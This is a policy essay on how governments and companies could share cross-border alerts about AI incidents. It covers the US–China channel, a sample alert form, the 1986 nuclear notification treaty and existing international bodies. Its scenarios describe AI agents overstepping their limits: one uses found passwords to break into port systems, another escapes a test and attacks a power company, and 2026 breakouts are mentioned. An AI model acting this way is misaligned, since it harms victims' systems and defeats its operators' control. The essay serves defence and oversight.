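Restricting a faulty model is usually the best first step when people in the country are using it. A hospital could turn off an AI agent's access to prescriptions but keep using the agent to summarize research. Blocking the whole service would also remove such harmless uses, which might leave hospitals that depend on them worse off.

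Blocking Australians' access to ChatGPT would not have helped in the Medicare case, because OpenAI ran the agent itself and the agent reached the portal over the internet. Australia could only repair the portal, replace the credentials and look for other places the agent had been. When a model is attacking a country's systems from outside, those steps matter more than any restriction on the country's own users.

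Other measures require action by the home state. In Ortega's proposal for the United States, a company notifies a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if needed. After investigating, the agency can require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards, which makes sense if rival models share the weakness. A state that receives an alert can normally only ask for such steps. The alert should therefore list what the developer has already switched off and what it would switch off for a single country on request.

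### What remains for an open-weight model

Hosting platforms can remove an open-weight model's file or attach a warning, which slows new downloads but does not stop existing copies from working. The developer can publish a corrected version, but criminals who prefer the old one won't install it.

An alert can help honest users find affected copies of a model by giving the model file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one parameter changes it, so a search for the hash would miss every modified copy, including the compressed versions that many people run on small computers. Users would therefore also need a description of the model's lineage, and often a test for the faulty behavior. If that test shows how to trigger the fault, it belongs in the restricted part of the alert.

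The remaining defenses against deliberate misuse are mostly outside the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, operators can install updates faster and disconnect equipment that doesn't need to be online. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, governments can tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory supplies. These measures work against any model with the same skill, whichever country is responsible for it, but they are slow and expensive, so the warning is most valuable before the weights are public.

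### A sample first alert

Suppose a Canadian developer, Corvane, hosts an AI agent called Tern that books freight for shipping firms. On February 10, 2027, Corvane discovers that Tern, without being told to, has been using passwords it found in shared documents to enter port scheduling systems. Canada sends this alert the next day.

| Field | Content | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Status | First alert, version 1, February 11, 14:00 UTC. Next update by February 14 | Public |
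| Type | Incident: an AI agent acted without authorization | Public |
| System | Tern 4.2, hosted by Corvane, in service since January 20 | Public |
| What Corvane observed | The agent used passwords from shared documents to enter port scheduling systems on February 2 and 6 | Public |
| Known victims | Names of two port operators, in Brazil and Poland | Restricted to the contact points of those two countries |
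| Not yet checked | Whether the agent changed any data, and anything it did before February 2 | Public |
| Who may be exposed | Ports whose customers use Tern for bookings | Public |
| Signs to look for | Network addresses and login patterns | Restricted to all contact points and the port operators they choose to inform |
| Corrective action so far | On February 10, Corvane stopped Tern from using any password it finds, for all customers | Public |
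| Requested action | Within 48 hours, replace passwords kept in shared documents and search logs back to January 20. Reply even if you find nothing | Public |
| Limits on use | Search your own records only. Do not try the passwords or probe other ports' systems | Restricted, with the signs to look for |
| Flaw in the scheduling software | A logged-in user can see other firms' cargo. The software's maker expects a fix by February 18 | Restricted to all contact points |
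| How to exploit that flaw | Technical details, held by the maker and Canada's cybersecurity agency. Canada will review this decision on February 18 | Withheld |
| How to reproduce Tern's behavior | Instructions and test setup, held by Corvane and Canadian testers. Canada will review this decision on February 25 | Withheld |
| Contact | A public email address, and a 24-hour telephone line for contact points | Email public, telephone restricted |

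Corvane hasn't examined the earlier logs, so the requested search goes back to January 20, when the version entered service, and the alert contains no statement that cargo data are safe. Contact points can see that Canada is withholding two items and when it will reconsider, so they can object. The public sees neither row, because revealing even that the scheduling software has an unfixed flaw could attract attackers.

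The public part still reveals that an AI agent may use unsecured passwords it finds. Corvane has already stopped Tern from doing so, but another company's agent may do the same, and ports can protect themselves only if they know about it.

An alert about a dangerous capability would have much more information in the restricted and withheld rows. If testers found that Tern could break into the cranes' control software, the first public version might contain only general advice to disconnect cranes from the internet, while contact points received the test results. If Tern were an open-weight model, the row for corrective action would be almost empty, and Canada would have to send the request to every port it could reach, whether or not the port's customers had ever used Tern.

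## Who should be connected to whom?

Canada could send its alert about Tern because every receiving state in that example had a contact point. Nobody has built such a network for AI. Warnings could reach other countries in at least four ways. Two governments could set up a private line. A group of willing states could share warnings among themselves. A universal body could relay warnings to everyone, as WHO does for disease. Or companies could write directly to the countries they have affected. In September 2026 the United States and China chose a private line, at least on paper.

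Small arrangements need far fewer connections. If each country has its own line to every other, *n* countries need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is one line for two countries, 45 for ten and 19,110 for the 196 countries bound by the IHR. With a central office, those 196 countries need only 196 lines, but every warning must pass through an extra step, and an outage at the office stops warnings across the whole network.

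### From New York to Shenzhen

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, as Elmgren and Koh recount.

The United States proposed an alert system on September 20, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the "notification mechanism" would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the Americans had kept chip export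 controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

It accepted within the week. On September 26, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments published short statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The Chinese text is almost identical but uses the term AI. Both statements also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

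According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, CNN reported on September 18 that an AI chatbot nearly caused a confrontation that spring. An American military analyst used it to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The commentary suggests that this incident led to the channel, but its only evidence is the order of the dates, and the two governments had been planning to talk about AI since May.

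On November 10 Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met there on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump listed super intelligence among the areas for cooperation. It does not mention the incident channel. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

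It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Five days after the summit, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as scheduled.

### What the two governments have settled

The United States and China have settled very little in public. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps, and nothing from Shenzhen filled them.

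| Question | Known from public statements | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models, by Bessent's account | Which incidents are serious, and who decides |
| Speed | Bessent expects prompt notice | Any deadline, and when the clock starts |
| Staffing | Bessent and He lead the AI talks | Which offices send and receive alerts, and whether anyone is there at night |
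| Contents | Nothing | What a notice must include, and what the sender may hold back |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Whether the recipient must reply, and what happens if a country stays silent |

Under Bessent's description, each government would warn about its own models. This doesn't cover dangers that American testers find in a Chinese open-weight model, or incidents whose origin nobody knows yet.

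Who leads the talks also matters. China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trade officials can reach their leaders quickly and already talk to each other often. But they are unlikely to know what a strange pattern in a server log means, and a quarrel over tariffs could end their meetings.

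The Chinese side may want a firmer arrangement than a telephone number. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November agenda with people involved in the negotiations. Its commentary, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists open questions including which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and how to deal with a side that fails to report. The last question would be unlikely to arise for a purely voluntary channel, though a commentary is not a negotiating position.

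### The case for a narrow channel

Before the September agreement, Elmgren and Koh of the policy institute IAPS made the fullest case for a two-country channel. They proposed a voluntary channel for technical facts, which would exclude attacks that one state attributes to the other.

Suppose an AI agent built on an American model escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers trace the attack to servers in Virginia. Without more information, their government could reasonably suspect an American cyberattack and prepare to retaliate. A call from the US government within the hour, explaining that the agent escaped and that its developer is shutting it down, might prevent retaliation that could not be undone. A warning sent to 196 countries would work poorly here, because the message has to be fast and frank and has to come from the government under suspicion.

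The existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to such a call. Calls on the telephone link between the two defense ministries require 48 hours' notice. The people at either end are not AI specialists, and the two governments have no shared terms for describing what an agent has done.

A voluntary channel also requires little of either country. It does not require China to open its laboratories or the United States to accept limits on its companies, and neither has to wait until almost 200 governments agree on a definition of "serious". But both countries still have weak domestic reporting rules, so each will miss incidents it should pass on. Elmgren and Koh accept this, but argue that waiting for mature domestic systems would take too long.

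They would have civilian agencies run the channel. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department already runs a comparable office for nuclear arms, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged routine notices with Moscow since 1988.

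That center's history suggests that a small channel can grow. It later began sending messages to dozens of other countries, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use it for cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the cyber link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, rather than to share technical information about a common danger. A US–China line could easily end up being used in the same way.

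### Unanswered calls and absent countries

The Beijing–Washington hotline failed in the crises of 1999 and 2001, when Chinese officials did not pick up. According to Elmgren and Koh, China also left the defense link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. They hope that civilian hosts and regular use between emergencies would make an AI channel more reliable.

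That may help a little. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the channel the two governments actually agreed on grew out of trade talks, and that their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Either dispute could give one side a reason to stop answering.

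How much harm an unanswered call does depends on the purpose of the call. A government trying to explain that an attack was an accident needs someone to listen, ask questions and believe it, while a government passing on the version number of a faulty model only needs someone to read and forward the message. An AI channel that sent written notices in a fixed format could therefore keep working through a diplomatic freeze better than a telephone line, as long as the sender was still willing to use it.

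Even when someone answers, the two sides may find it hard to believe each other. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A country could also send a false notice as a cover story. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. These would at least let each side learn how the other writes when nothing is wrong.

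Other countries complain, more simply, that the channel excludes them. The known victims of the AI breakouts of 2026 include an Australian government agency, the platform Hugging Face and the US State Department. A channel between the US and China would have warned none of them. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, an incident must endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response, so the Australian Medicare breach would probably not have qualified even if Australia had been included.

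The exclusion could also become a habit. Two home states that learn of a dangerous capability may both see an advantage in keeping the information between themselves. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. China has long held that position and gives up nothing by repeating it. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quotes, called the mechanism a precedent that other countries may follow.

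### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A warning treaty can come together quickly. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms with contamination from outside, and the Soviet Union did not announce an accident until that evening. On September 26, five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention needed only three states to enter into force, and did so on October 27. More than 120 countries have since joined, including the United States, China and Russia.

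The drafters moved quickly partly out of fright and partly because much of the groundwork was done. The IAEA already existed, and in 1985 it had published voluntary guidelines on which events to report and how to share information about them. The drafters turned much of that work into law. This is an argument for writing a common reporting form and definitions for AI now, while no treaty is in sight.

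The Convention is thin. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The country where it happens has three main duties:

1. It must "forthwith" notify the states that the release may physically affect, and the IAEA, of the nature, time and exact location of the accident.
2. It must promptly send the information it has that would help them limit the harm, such as the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective steps it is taking, and then keep this up to date.
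3. It must name a contact point that is available at all times, and answer other countries' questions as far as reasonably practicable.

It may notify the others directly or through the IAEA. For accidents with nuclear weapons, notification is voluntary, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to sign. An AI treaty would probably need a similar exception for military systems, and the treaty would then not cover the cargo ship incident.

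Nobody inspects countries to check whether they have kept an accident quiet, and there is no penalty for keeping quiet. The treaty also sets no deadline in hours for reporting. Accidents with serious effects across borders are rare, so the treaty has had few real tests and countries have made few formal notifications under it. The largest test was Fukushima in 2011. Japan kept the IAEA informed, but South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea.

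In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the Convention's duty to notify arguably never applied. Still, although the Convention gave governments a way to send warnings, it did almost nothing if a government stayed silent.

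A network of air filters that no single government controlled exposed the release. No equivalent network exists for detecting misbehaving AI agents, so a thin AI treaty would start without one. The treaty's words "physically affect" would also be hard to apply. A country can use the wind direction to guess which neighbors lie in the path of a cloud, but a developer whose agent has been collecting passwords may have to read the agent's logs before it knows which countries to alert.

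### What existing bodies can do now

The international network of government AI institutes is already a group of willing states. It began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not among them. The institutes have jointly tested models in several languages and AI agents, so their staff know one another and have compared methods. If one institute saw a model behave dangerously, others could try to reproduce the result within days, which would reduce false alarms.

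But the network was not designed for emergencies. The name it adopted in late 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes its work fairly well. Its members have no duty to warn one another, and an institute that tests models is not necessarily the office that receives reports of break-ins. After OpenAI emailed another agency, the Medicare news took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute. An alert from a foreign institute might also have gone to the wrong office and been delayed.

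The OECD could supply the definitions and the reporting form, since it already has both. It also monitors news stories and has run a product recalls portal since 2012. But it has no duty desk and no power to ask a government what happened, and its form would need new fields for corrective action and for requests to recipients.

The United Nations has the membership that the others lack. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The panel could tell governments which kinds of failure are becoming common. But neither body takes reports of individual incidents, and the panel's yearly assessments are too infrequent to serve as urgent warnings.

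A less famous UN project, a global directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, is closer to what an alert system needs. The UN has kept the directory since 2024, with both diplomatic and technical contacts. More than 100 countries have joined, and the UN secretariat sends test messages to see who answers. Joining does not oblige a country to warn anyone, and the directory was not designed for AI. But the people in it are often the right ones to tell when an AI agent has broken into a server, and adding a category for AI incidents is far easier than founding an agency.

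Companies have their own agreement to share warnings, made through the Frontier Model Forum. When the Forum announced the agreement in 2025, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Engineers at these firms can understand a technical warning at once and search their own models for the same weakness, probably faster than any ministry could. But no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, and neither do the banks, ports and hospitals that a failure would hit. The simplest improvement would be for members to also send their home state's contact point any warning about a danger to the public.

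Many countries would have little to contribute at first. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined public information about 24 countries. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Gaps were especially clear in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. The assessment covers what governments have published, so it could miss confidential arrangements, and its sample was not meant to represent the world. Most countries will be receivers, though, and a country can receive a warning without being able to produce one.

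The Future Society, a policy institute, has proposed filling this gap with a permanent shared system. Its report, which Caio Vieira Machado co-wrote, sets out six pillars of "cross-border AI incident infrastructure", according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. The premise is that harm from general-purpose AI crosses borders and that the existing ways of sharing information and responding are inadequate. Events in 2026 support that premise. A direct line between two capitals can carry a message, but somebody must also collect and compare reports, decide who is exposed and check what recipients did. Such infrastructure would serve a country like Australia far better than the US–China channel. It would also take much longer to build, and the governments that would have to pay for it have not yet said who will answer calls in Washington.

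### Comparing the four arrangements

| | Two governments | Group of willing states | Universal body | Companies to affected countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, if somebody answers | Hours | Hours to days, because an extra office must check and relay | Minutes, once the company has decided to write |
| Coverage | Two countries | Perhaps 10 to 30 | Nearly everyone | Only the victims that the company can identify |
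| Trust | Low, and dependent on the politics of the week | Fairly high | Mixed | Hard for the recipient to verify |
| Secrecy | Best, with two offices | Good | Weakest | Good, though the company decides what to leave out |
| Cost | Very low | Low | Highest | Low for governments |

Wider coverage makes alerts slower. It also makes them harder to keep secret, because every extra office can leak, though a universal body could send the sensitive details to only some countries.

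It is harder to say how much trust matters. Australia and the United States are close allies, but OpenAI's delay shows that trust between governments is of little use when the company hasn't told either of them. China and the United States deeply distrust each other, but each has a strong interest in knowing when an apparent attack was an accident. A channel can work without trust if the recipient can easily check the message, for instance by searching its own logs for a listed address.

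Direct warnings from companies pass through the fewest intermediaries and probably contain the best information, but they depend entirely on the sender's judgment. A company knows better than anyone which server its agent entered, but it also has a commercial reason to describe the entry as harmless. A dangerous capability has no victim yet, so the company has nobody obvious to warn.

The cost of a universal network is mostly round-the-clock staffing. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 35 of them, a single desk needs 4.8 people, or five to six after allowing for holidays and illness. Five for each of 196 countries is 980 people, which is a lot for warnings that may come a few times a month. But few countries would need to hire them. Most have a national computer emergency team, and all parties to the IHR have a health focal point that WHO can reach at any hour. An existing desk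 could also take AI alerts if its staff had a list of whom to call at night.

### How to link them

The four options can be combined. The 1986 Convention lets a country notify others directly or through the IAEA, and the same choice would suit AI. A country would send urgent facts directly to the countries most exposed, and a central office would make sure that all the others were told.

This works only if every message uses the same form. A company, its home state and a foreign victim may all report the same event, and an official who receives three differently worded accounts may think there were three incidents. A shared reference number would prevent this confusion. With fixed fields like those in Canada's alert, the form could go over a bilateral line, through the network of institutes or from a company's security team without being rewritten, and a machine could translate it reliably.

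Second, every country needs a contact point that outsiders can find and reach at any hour. Without one, a warning can end up in an inbox for public tips, as OpenAI's did in Australia. The contact points also need regular testing. The IAEA runs exercises to check whether national offices respond to its messages, so a country that fails one can fix the problem before a real emergency.

Third, a private channel needs a rule about passing warnings on. If China tells the United States that a Chinese open-weight model can break into a common type of hospital system, Washington should not be free to withhold the warning from other countries because it arrived in confidence. The two governments could agree that either may forward the basic facts to other countries after, say, 24 hours, unless the sender explains why that would increase the danger. China might then share less, but that risk seems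 worth taking when hospitals everywhere are in danger. A message meant to explain an apparent attack could stay private.

Having several routes also protects against a failure in any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning must pass through the home state, a central office and the receiving state's contact point, and that each has a 95% chance of passing it on in time. The warning then gets through about 86% of the time. If the company also writes directly to the receiving state, and that message independently gets through 60% of the time, the chance that at least one arrives is about 94%. The gain would be smaller if both messages went to the same inbox, because both could then go unread.

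Suppose a Chinese developer discovers one morning that its hosted agent has entered hospital booking systems in Kenya, Peru and the United States. The developer fills in the form once and sends it to the contact points of those three countries and China. Beijing calls Washington to say that this was not an attack and that the developer has stopped the agent. Kenya's contact point wakes the hospital's security team, which starts searching its logs. A central office numbers the report and sends the public part to every other country, and the AI institutes begin testing whether rival agents do the same thing. Kenya and Peru still get their warning if Beijing decides not to call Washington that day.
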